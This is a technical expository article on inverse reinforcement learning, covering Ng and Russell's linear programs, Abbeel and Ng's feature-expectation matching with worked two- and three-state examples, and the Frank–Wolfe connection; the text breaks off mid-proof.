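# Apprenticeship learning by inverse reinforcement learning: from Ng and Russell (2000) and Neu and Szepesvári (2007) to adversarial methods

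## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function an agent is trying to maximise from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone supplies the reward function, which gives each step a numerical score, and an algorithm finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the highest total reward over time. Apprenticeship learning is the task of learning from an expert's demonstrations to perform about as well as the expert, either through IRL or by copying the expert's actions directly.

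The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem under the name "inverse reinforcement learning" in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), he and Andrew Ng worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal and gave three algorithms for finding one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace older, related problems to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work in control theory and to econometrics, where economists have since the 1980s estimated people's preferences from their sequences of choices.

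One of Ng and Russell's two motives was scientific. Reinforcement learning might be a good model of how animals and people learn, but testing this requires knowing what reward the animal is pursuing. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples, citing Ng and Russell's introduction for both. A bee presumably weighs nectar against the effort of flying, but nobody knows in advance how much weight it gives each. Biologists still use IRL this way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) models long stretches of free animal behaviour as a chain of shorter decision problems, each with its own reward.

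The other, practical motive was that the reward is hard to write down for many tasks. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated this with highway driving. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays off the curb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. A reward function for driving needs a weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify the weights. In their experience, engineers tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, whereas someone teaching a young adult to drive demonstrates. Abbeel and Ng remark that drivers may be maximising their "personal happiness", but a learning algorithm needs that goal expressed as a function of the state of the road.

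Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a sensible first attempt at a reward for a car merging onto a freeway. The car earns +1 whenever it closes the speed gap to the nearby traffic and −1 whenever it widens it. That reward teaches the car to match speeds but not how much room to leave in front or behind, so the designer has to tune it. Hand-tuning would be infeasible at the scale of the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, in which Google Maps researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

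### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this work models the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

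The value of a policy from a state s is the discounted reward that an agent following it can expect:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the same sum with the first action fixed at a and the policy π in charge afterwards. Q*(s, a) is the highest such value that any policy can reach, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

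Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

In words, the best an agent can do after taking a in s is to collect the immediate reward and then act as well as possible from the next state. The equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for Q* reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeating the step drives both to the same answer. An agent that always picks an action with the highest Q* acts optimally.

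Finding Q* can take a lot of computation, which matters for IRL because an algorithm that tests many candidate rewards may have to solve the whole problem again for each one. One pass through the equation takes on the order of |A||S|² arithmetic operations for |S| states and |A| actions, and convergence is slow when γ is close to 1.

In the inverse problem, the learner has every part of the MDP except the reward function r. Instead, it has either the expert's policy or, more realistically, demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions.

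### Linear rewards, feature expectations and occupancy measures

Most of the early algorithms assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numerical descriptions φ₁, …, φ_k of a state or of a state and action together. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car has just hit something and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the features and the learner has to find the weights w:

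r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a) = w·φ(s, a)

The features determine how restrictive it is to assume a linear reward. Abbeel and Ng point out that any reward function is linear if every state-action pair has its own feature, but the learner must then find one weight for each pair.

Linearity has a useful consequence. Write V(π) for the value of a policy averaged over the starting states. Then

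V(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

= E[ Σ_t γ^t w·φ(s_t, a_t) ]

= w·E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) ] = w·μ(π)

The first line is the definition, the second substitutes the linear reward, and the third moves w outside the expectation, since w is the same at every step. The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so a learner can estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over recorded trajectories without knowing the expert's reward. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value for any w.

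The occupancy measure does the same job without features. It is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

d_π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The value of a policy π is the sum of d_π(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, where d_π is the policy's occupancy measure. Its feature expectations are the sum of d_π(s, a) φ(s, a) over the same pairs. Two policies with equal occupancy measures therefore have the same value under every reward function on states and actions. Equal feature expectations guarantee this only for rewards that are linear combinations of the chosen features.

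### A two-state example

A small MDP can illustrate these definitions. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move", which always do what their names suggest. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert starts in A, moves to B and stays there.

Give each state one indicator feature, equal to 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. The expert is in A at step 0, which contributes 1, and in B from step 1 onwards, which contributes 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Its feature expectations are (1, 9). Only two other patterns are possible for an agent that starts in A and has a fixed action for each state:

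| Behaviour from A | Feature expectations | Value if w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Move to B, then stay (the expert) | (1, 9) | 9 |
| Stay in A forever | (10, 0) | 0 |
| Move at every step | (5.26, 4.74) | 4.74 |

Each pair sums to 10 because the agent is always in exactly one of the states. The last column assumes a reward of 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A. The Bellman equation gives the same values: Q*(B, stay) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so Q*(A, move) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting a step first gives Q*(A, stay) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it is better to move at once.

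### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning ignores the reward. It treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and fits a policy that makes those actions likely. It needs no model of the environment and does not assume that the expert acts optimally. In the two-state example it works perfectly, because the clone only has to learn "move" in A and "stay" in B.

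In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2007) call cloning a direct method and observe that it may learn a poor policy in the parts of the state space that the expert avoids, because it has few samples there. Suppose the example had a third state, C, and "move" occasionally slipped and sent the agent there. If the expert never slipped during recording, the clone has no data on what to do in C. A learner that has inferred that B is the state to be in, and that knows the transition probabilities, can plan a way back. Neu and Szepesvári call this the indirect approach and expect that it might need less data, because the model of the environment fills in what the demonstrations leave out, and that model can be learned from samples unrelated to the expert's. But the inference depends on the features. If C has its own indicator,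 demonstrations that never reach C may provide little information about its weight.

A clone's own mistakes can also lead it into unfamiliar states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. The robot then sees something that no demonstration contained, so it is more likely to err again and drift further off. Researchers call this compounding error, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) traces discussion of it to Dean Pomerleau's work in 1988.

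How quickly a clone's errors grow depends on the setting. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), with discrete states and actions the gap between a clone's error in training and in use grows at most with the square of the number of steps, and a different loss function can remove the dependence on length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the system being controlled is stable, though demonstrations with good coverage avoid the problem. So the case against cloning is weaker than the early IRL papers make it sound. *Physical AI* also reports that cloning from human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the comparison could not, and attributes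 cloning's failures to factors such as data coverage rather than to supervised learning itself.

The other argument for inferring a reward is that it transfers to new environments. Arora and Doshi note that a small change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward stays valid and the learner can use it to plan again. Abbeel and Ng go further and say that reinforcement learning is founded on the presupposition that the reward is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. This need not hold for every task. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) recommends asking in each case whether the reward or the policy is the simpler description. For a four-legged robot choosing footholds, the reward is the better description, because a rule for scoring footholds carries over to new terrain.

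### Two different aims

The transfer argument works for the expert's actual reward, but not necessarily for every reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour. In the two-state example, the expert might value being in B, while the learner infers a reward of 1 for choosing "move" in A or "stay" in B, and 0 for anything else. Planning with this reward gives exactly the expert's behaviour. But if the two actions in A are swapped, so that "move" keeps the agent there and "stay" takes it to B, the expert will choose "stay" and go to B. The learner will keep choosing "move", earning its inferred reward of 1 at every step, and never leave A.

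Recovering the reward and matching the expert's performance are thus separate aims, and a method can achieve the second without the first. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) distinguish the task of learning the reward for its own sake, as when someone wants to learn a person's preferences, from the task of learning a policy. Abbeel and Ng aimed to learn a policy. They guarantee performance close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, but say that their algorithm may never find that reward.

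Economists usually need the reward itself. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The researchers wanted to know what a lower tax would do, but the tax had varied little in the past. They therefore estimated car buyers' preferences and computed how people with those preferences would behave under other tax rates. Even a perfect imitation of the buyers' behaviour under the old tax would not have answered the question.

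The two aims also call for different measures of success. Arora and Doshi explain that comparing the inferred reward with the true one number by number is misleading, because doubling every reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, while changing a few entries can alter it completely. Counting the states where the expert's policy and the learned one disagree is not much better, since one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task. They prefer the inverse learning error, which is the difference in value between the two policies under the true reward. This error can be calculated only in test problems where the experimenter knows the true reward, and it measures performance, so it can be zero even when the inferred reward is badly wrong.

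In the two-state example, any policy with feature expectations (1, 9) matches the expert's performance. However, the expert's behaviour does not determine its reward, because the behaviour is optimal under every pair of weights in which B's weight is at least as large as A's. This includes (0, 0), under which all behaviour is equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy.

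## Ng and Russell's three algorithms (2000)

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell used what they called "natural heuristics" to choose among the many rewards that make a given policy optimal. Their first algorithm applies when there are finitely many states and the learner knows the expert's action in each one. The second extends it to infinitely many states, and the third needs only recorded trajectories.

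### When a reward makes a policy optimal

Suppose an MDP has n states and its reward depends only on the state, so that the reward function is a list R of n numbers. Rename the actions so that the expert's choice is called a₁ in every state. For each action a, let P_a be the n × n matrix whose row for state s holds the probabilities of moving from s to each state under a. Then the expert's policy is optimal if and only if

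(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inequality must hold in every row, one for each state. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value V(s) of the expert's policy from each state. So the condition means that taking another action for one step never leads, on average, to a more valuable next state than a₁ does.

The proof has two parts. The first expresses the expert's values in terms of R. If an agent always takes a₁, the value of a state is its reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, so V = R + γP_a₁V. Rearranging gives (I − γP_a₁)V = R. This equation has exactly one solution for the same reason the Bellman equation does, so V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R.

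The second part, which Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* set out, starts from the Bellman equation. A policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action improves on it, that is, when for every state s and action a

R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a₁)V(s′) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a)V(s′)

The term R(s) cancels because the reward does not depend on the action. Dividing by γ leaves P_a₁V ≥ P_aV, and substituting the formula for V gives the condition. Every step is reversible, so the condition is necessary and sufficient. If the inequality is strict in every row, always taking a₁ is the only optimal policy.

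### How many rewards satisfy the condition

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, because multiplying both sides of the inequality by a positive number preserves it, and so is the sum of two solutions. Juneja (2020), in notes on the paper, points out that any constant reward also works, because it makes every state equally valuable, so no action can lead to a better one. Adding a constant to a solution therefore gives another solution.

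More data about the expert's choices would not help, because the condition already assumes that the learner knows all of them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with noticing this in 1998. They study which other observations would narrow down the reward function, such as seeing the same expert act under a different discount factor.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the possibilities geometrically. Each combination of a state and an alternative action gives one vector F, and the reward must satisfy F·R ≥ 0 for all of them. If one reward makes all these products strictly positive, so do infinitely many others, even ignoring scale. In other problems, every solution leaves a tie between the expert's action and an alternative in at least one state, so the expert's policy can be optimal but never uniquely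 optimal. They also list a case in which only the zero reward works. Constant rewards always work, so strictly speaking this case cannot occur, but in some problems only constant rewards work.

The two-state example is such a problem when the expert moves at every step. Moving is optimal in A only if B is at least as valuable as A, and optimal in B only if A is at least as valuable as B. The two states must therefore have equal values, which requires equal rewards, r_A = r_B.

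### The linear program for a known policy

To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which deviating from the expert's policy is costly. For each state they took the gap between the expert's action and the next-best action, and they maximised the sum of these gaps. Multiplying R by a large number would make the gaps as large as one likes, so they limited each reward to a maximum size R_max. They also preferred small rewards, and subtracted a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards (an L1 penalty). As Komanduru and Honorio restate it, the problem is to

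maximise Σ_s min_{a ≠ a₁} [(P_a₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to (P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a ≠ a₁, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every s

where P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s. The bracket is the gap in Q between a₁ and a, divided by γ.

This problem can be written as a linear program even though it maximises a minimum. The standard method adds a variable z_s for each state and requires it to be no larger than the bracket for any alternative action. Maximising the sum of the z_s then makes each one equal to the smallest bracket for its state. A similar variable, at least as large as both R(s) and −R(s), replaces each absolute value. The resulting program has 3n variables, and standard software solves it efficiently. The learner computes the matrix inverse only once and never has to solve an MDP for a candidate reward, which most later methods must do repeatedly.

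Arora and Doshi classify this as a maximum-margin method, which looks for the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

In the two-state example the expert moves in A and stays in B, so a₁ means "go to B" and the only alternative means "go to A". From B the expert collects r_B forever, so V(B) = 10r_B. From A it collects r_A once and then continues from B, so V(A) = r_A + 9r_B. In both states the bracket equals V(B) − V(A) = r_B − r_A. The linear program is therefore to

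maximise 2(r_B − r_A) − λ(|r_A| + |r_B|)

subject to r_B ≥ r_A, |r_A| ≤ 1 and |r_B| ≤ 1

taking R_max = 1. Raising r_B from zero gains 2 per unit and costs λ, and lowering r_A from zero does the same. For λ below 2 the answer is therefore (r_A, r_B) = (−1, 1), and for λ above 2 it is (0, 0). At exactly 2, every reward with r_A between −1 and 0 and r_B between 0 and 1 is equally good.

The expert's behaviour contributed only the inequality r_B ≥ r_A. The numbers −1 and 1 come from the bound, and a bound of 5 would have given (−5, 5). The jump to zero also occurs in general, because doubling every reward doubles both the total gap and the penalty. If any set of rewards has a positive score, scaling it up raises the score until one of its entries reaches the bound. If none does, setting every reward to zero scores at least as well as any other choice. λ therefore determines whether the program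 produces rewards that express any preference.

The heuristics do little harm in this example. If the true reward is (0, 1), the answer (−1, 1) is twice that reward minus 1, a transformation that never changes which behaviour is optimal. Restricting rewards to states also rules out a reward for choosing particular actions, which failed to transfer when the two actions in A were swapped.

A third state, C, is enough to cause trouble. Let the agent go from any state to any other in one step, or stay put, and let the expert always choose B. The constraints become r_B ≥ r_A and r_B ≥ r_C, and the objective becomes

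3(r_B − max(r_A, r_C)) − λ(|r_A| + |r_B| + |r_C|)

With rewards between −1 and 1, the solution (r_A, r_B, r_C) is (−1, 1, −1) for λ between 0 and 1.5, (0, 1, 0) for λ between 1.5 and 3, and (0, 0, 0) above that. Ng and Russell chose the L1 penalty to encourage rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, as in the middle range. But A and C receive the same reward for every positive λ, because making one of them worse than the other would add to the penalty without widening the gap to the next-best action. The expert may much prefer A to C, and would then go to A if B closed, but a learner using the inferred reward would have no reason to choose A over C.

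The program also assumes the transition probabilities are known. Komanduru and Honorio tested what happens when the learner has to estimate them from samples. They generated thirty random MDPs with five states and five actions, and another thirty with seven of each, all with a discount factor of 0.1. For each they computed a reward from the estimated probabilities and checked whether it made the expert's policy optimal under the true ones. Ng and Russell's program succeeded far less often than an alternative that minimises the sum of absolute rewards while requiring every gap to be at least 1. With enough samples, the alternative succeeded almost every time. A likely reason for the difference is that the original constraints allow a gap of zero, which a small estimation error can make negative. Requiring a gap of at least 1 also excludes the all-zero reward.

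The number of samples needed can be large. Komanduru and Honorio's guarantee for n states and k actions requires on the order of (n²/β²) log(nk) samples, where β measures how clearly any reward can separate the expert's actions from the rest. In their tests β was about 0.0032, which makes 1/β² nearly 100,000. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to n log n.

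### Linear features and sampled constraints

When a state consists of continuous quantities, such as a car's position and velocity, the reward cannot be a finite list. Searching over all possible reward functions would require the calculus of variations, which Ng and Russell considered impractical, so they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features.

Let V_i(s) be the value of the expert's policy if feature φ_i alone were the reward. Then the policy's value under R is w₁V₁(s) + … + w_kV_k(s), and the optimality condition at state s becomes

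g(s, a) = Σ_i w_i ( E[V_i(s′) | s, a₁] − E[V_i(s′) | s, a] ) ≥ 0 for every a ≠ a₁

This constraint is still linear in the weights, but it must hold at infinitely many states, so Ng and Russell imposed it only on a finite sample of states, S₀.

There was a second difficulty. The chosen features may be unable to express any informative reward under which the expert is optimal. As Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, explains, Ng and Russell replaced the strict constraints with a soft penalty for this reason, and they bounded the weights. The program then has the form

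maximise Σ_{s in S₀} min_{a ≠ a₁} p(g(s, a)), subject to |w_i| ≤ 1

where p(x) = x if x is positive and p(x) = cx if x is negative, for some c greater than 1. A violation thus costs more than a gap of the same size earns. The problem remains a linear program because p(x) is the smaller of x and cx.

A reward that satisfies the condition at the sampled states may still violate it between them. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, solved this problem for states on an interval. They choose points so that every state lies close to one of them, and require the condition to hold with a margin of at least 1 at each point. If the margin cannot change too quickly from one state to the next, it stays positive everywhere. Their algorithm also estimates the transition probabilities and, if these are smooth enough, returns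 with high probability a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. The guarantee covers only the policy's optimality, so it does not remove degeneracy.

### Learning from trajectories

The first two algorithms require the expert's action in every state, or at least in every sampled one, and an observer rarely has that. Ng and Russell's third algorithm uses recorded trajectories together with the ability to simulate other policies. It keeps the linear reward, so an estimate of the expert's feature expectations is enough to estimate the expert's value for any weights. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out the procedure, which in terms of feature expectations is as follows:

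1. Start with one randomly generated policy, π₁, and estimate its feature expectations by simulation.
2. Find weights that favour the expert over all the policies generated so far, by maximising Σ_j p(w·μ_E − w·μ(π_j)) subject to |w_i| ≤ 1, where μ_E is the estimate for the expert and p is the same penalty function as before.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find an optimal policy for these weights, and add it to the list.
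4. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the new policy is close enough to the expert.

In the two-state example, suppose the random policy stays in A. Its feature expectations are (10, 0) and the expert's are (1, 9), so the linear program maximises −9w_A + 9w_B. The solution is (−1, 1). The optimal policy for those weights goes to B and stays there, as the expert does, so one round is enough.

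Step 2 compares only total values from the starting state. It no longer tests the expert's individual choices, and it does not determine what the expert would do in unvisited states. Each round also requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Parr calls the algorithm "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng kept the loop, replaced the linear program with a quadratic one and proved an upper bound on the number of rounds.

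### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested each algorithm on a small problem whose true reward they knew. Shaz-5 later repeated all three tests in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*.

The first experiment used a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left square and tries to reach the upper-right one, which carries the only reward and ends the episode. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Given the policy of a trained agent, the first algorithm produced a reward that Shaz-5 describes as a close approximation of the true one. Ng and Russell also varied λ, and larger values gave simpler rewards, according to The Gradient.

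Ng and Russell tested the second algorithm on the "mountain car", a standard problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 for every step before the goal. Ng and Russell let the inferred reward depend on position alone, as a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped (Gaussian) functions. In Shaz-5's replication, the inferred reward captured the structure of the true reward. It could not be expected to match the scale as well, because the bound on the weights determines the scale.

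The third problem was a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1. Each action moved the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus noise. The true reward was 1 inside the corner square where both coordinates were at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. The agent could enter and leave that square freely. The features were two-dimensional Gaussian functions. Shaz-5 calls the solutions reasonable.

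These experiments show that the algorithms can work, but the tasks are easy cases for the heuristics. The grids have a single rewarded region, which suits a preference for rewards that are zero almost everywhere. In the mountain-car task, the designers knew that the reward depended on position, so they could leave velocity out. A task like highway driving has neither advantage, because several considerations compete and nobody knows the right features in advance.

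### Experts who are not optimal

Ng and Russell presented their criteria as heuristics and accepted that others might be useful. According to The Gradient, they also identified suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for further research. All three algorithms assume that the expert acts optimally, which human experts rarely do.

A single mistake by the expert can make the first algorithm fail. In the three-state example, suppose that the expert correctly goes to B from A and stays in B, but mistakenly stays in C. The constraints for A and B require B to be at least as valuable as C, and the constraint for C requires the reverse, so r_B must equal r_C. The next-best action in every state is then as good as the expert's, so all the gaps are zero. For any positive λ, the program returns a reward of zero everywhere, even though the expert chose correctly in two of the three states.

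This mistake would not affect the third algorithm if the trajectories start in A, because the expert never reaches C, but a mistake along the trajectory can. Suppose that the expert in the two-state example values B but moves at every step, which gives it feature expectations of about (5.26, 4.74). If the random policy stays in A, the first round yields the weights (−1, 1), which are right apart from scale and an added constant. The optimal policy for these weights goes to B and stays there, so it does better than the expert. In the next round the linear program counts this as a violation. If violations count double, the program's best solution is to set the two weights equal, which makes all behaviour equally good.

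The learner had found the reward the expert was trying to maximize and a policy that earned more of it than the expert did, but it rejected both. To avoid this, it would need a model of how the expert makes mistakes, so that a policy that outperforms the expert does not automatically count as evidence against the reward.

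## Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature expectations (2004)

Ng and Russell's third algorithm looks for reward weights under which the expert outscores every other policy. Abbeel and Ng changed the goal to finding a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. Their algorithm tries different rewards only as a means of finding such a policy. They assume that the expert tries to maximise a linear reward, but not that it succeeds.

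### Why close feature expectations are enough

Suppose that every feature depends only on the state and lies between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. No reward is then larger than 1 in size. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations and ‖x‖ for the ordinary (Euclidean) length of a vector x. If a policy π satisfies ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε, its value is within ε of the expert's:

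|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The equality holds because the value of a policy is w·μ(π). The next step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The last step holds because the length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1.

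Nothing in this argument depends on the particular weights, so it covers every linear reward of this size, including the expert's.

A policy whose feature expectations are far from the expert's can still lose little or nothing. In the two-state example, the policy that moves at every step has feature expectations (5.26, 4.74), at a distance of 6.03 from the expert's (1, 9), but under the reward (0, 1) it loses only 4.26. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives a tighter bound. If the absolute values of the reward weights add up to 1, the worst possible reward puts all its weight on the feature with the largest gap, so the loss cannot exceed that gap. In the example, the gap is 4.26 for both features, which equals the loss.

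The true reward may also not be a weighted sum of the chosen features. If it differs from such a sum by at most e in every state, the difference changes the value of each policy by at most e/(1 − γ), so the learner loses at most a further 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to 2 units to the loss, out of a possible value of 100.

### The max-margin algorithm

To find a policy with the right feature expectations, Abbeel and Ng keep Ng and Russell's loop of guessing a reward and planning for it, but they choose the weights differently. In each round they look for the weights that give the expert the largest lead over all the policies so far. That is, they

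maximise t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_j + t for every policy j in the list, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

where μ_j holds the feature expectations of policy j, and policy 0 is the arbitrary one that the learner starts with. If t ≤ ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it computes an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, adds it to the list and begins the next round.

Ng and Russell added up the expert's leads over the earlier policies and limited each weight separately. Abbeel and Ng instead use the smallest lead, t, and limit the length of the whole weight vector. This limit is quadratic in the weights, so finding them takes a quadratic program. The problem is the same as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. The expert's feature expectations form one group and those of the learner's policies form the other. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning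 and mimicry* describes the loop as one component learning to tell the expert from every strategy tried so far, while the other searches for a strategy that passes as the expert's. Adversarial methods later replaced the margin with a neural-network classifier.

The margin t is also the distance from μ_E to the nearest weighted average of the points μ₀, μ₁, and so on. When the algorithm stops, some weighted average of the policies therefore has feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

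It also follows that, for every allowed reward, at least one policy in the list is no more than ε worse than the expert. Which one depends on the reward, which the learner does not know. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways around this. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one that behaves acceptably. With k features, k + 1 policies are enough, because any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. Alternatively, the learner can use another quadratic program to find the weighted average of the policies' feature expectations that is closest to μ_E. It then draws one policy at the start of each run, using the weights as probabilities, and follows it to the end.

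### The two-state example

The algorithm starts with the policy that stays in A, which has feature expectations (10, 0). The expert's are (1, 9), so the difference is (−9, 9). The best weights are the unit vector in that direction, (−0.71, 0.71), and they give the expert a lead of 12.7. The optimal policy for these weights moves to B and stays there. Its feature expectations are also (1, 9), so the expert has no lead over it under any weights. The margin is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops after one round of planning.

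If the true reward was (0, 1), the learner now behaves exactly as it should, but it found the reward (−0.71, 0.71) instead. With only two states, this error is harmless because the two rewards differ only by a scale factor and an added constant.

In the three-state example, where the expert goes from A to B and stays, the error affects how the weights rank A and C. If the learner's first policy stays in A, the weights for (A, B, C) are (−0.71, 0.71, 0), which rank C above A. If its first policy goes to C and stays there, the weights are (0, 0.71, −0.71), which rank A above C. In both cases the next policy matches the expert perfectly and the algorithm stops. The inferred preference between A and C therefore comes from the learner's arbitrary first policy, not the expert.

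### When the expert makes mistakes

Ng and Russell's algorithm failed on the expert that values B but moves at every step. For this expert, the max-margin algorithm again starts from "stay in A", finds the weights (−0.71, 0.71), and then finds the policy that goes to B and stays. The expert's feature expectations, (5.26, 4.74), lie on the line between those of the two policies, (10, 0) and (1, 9), so the margin is zero and the algorithm stops.

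The list now contains a policy worth 9 under the true reward, while the expert's is worth 4.74. A designer who looks through the list can choose the better one. If the learner instead mixes policies to match the expert's feature expectations of (5.26, 4.74), it stays in A forever with probability 47% and goes to B with probability 53%. This mixture has exactly the expert's value, so the learner loses as much value as the expert does through its mistakes. It does so without making the same mistakes, since it moves at most once in a run and the expert moves at every step.

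The learner can replace any mixture with a single policy that has the same feature expectations, so it does not have to draw a policy at the start. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) restates this result, which is from Syed, Bowling and Schapire. The single policy takes each action in a state with a probability equal to that action's share of the mixture's total discounted visits to the state. In this example, this policy leaves A with a probability of 10% at each step and never leaves B.

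No informative reward would lead a planner to that policy. The policy is optimal only if staying in A and leaving are equally good, which requires A and B to have the same reward. Every policy is then optimal. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) treat apprenticeship learning as one of a family of problems in which the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure. They prove that for some of these problems, no fixed reward has exactly the correct solutions as its optimal policies. A learner that saves only its last set of weights may therefore be unable to recover a policy that matches the expert.

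### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng also gave a version that needs no quadratic program. It keeps a single running point m, which starts at μ₀. In each round the weights are simply w = μ_E − m, and the margin is the length of w. After planning for these weights, the learner moves m towards the new policy's feature expectations μ_new, stopping at the point on the line closest to μ_E:

m ← m + α(μ_new − m), where α = (μ_new − m)·(μ_E − m) / ‖μ_new − m‖²

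For the expert that moves at every step, α is 0.53, the same share for the policy that goes to B as before.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues recognised this as the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the function is half the squared distance to μ_E, and the set contains the feature expectations of all policies and their mixtures. Its corners come from policies with one fixed action per state. A 5 × 5 grid with four actions has 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, such policies, too many to list when looking for the point nearest the expert. Each step of Frank–Wolfe needs only the corner furthest in a given direction, and finding it is an ordinary planning problem with a known reward.

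The connection led to two improvements. The first restricts α to the range from 0 to 1. Without this restriction, α can fall outside the range when an estimate of μ_E from a few demonstrations lies outside the set, and the running point is then no longer a mixture of policies. The second adds "away steps", which reduce the weight of policies that the learner added early and no longer needs. With these steps, the squared distance shrinks each round by at least a constant factor that depends on the shape of the set. In tests on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues found that away steps brought the learner closer to the expert in the same number of rounds.

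### How many rounds the algorithm needs

Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1 states that both versions reach a margin of at most ε after a number of rounds on the order of

(k / ((1 − γ)²ε²)) log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

The proof measures the progress of one round. Let d be the distance from the running point m to μ_E. The planner finds the best policy for the weights μ_E − m. The expert's policy was among the candidates, so the new policy scores at least as well as the expert's under these weights. This means μ_new lies at least as far from m as μ_E does, measured in the direction from m to μ_E.

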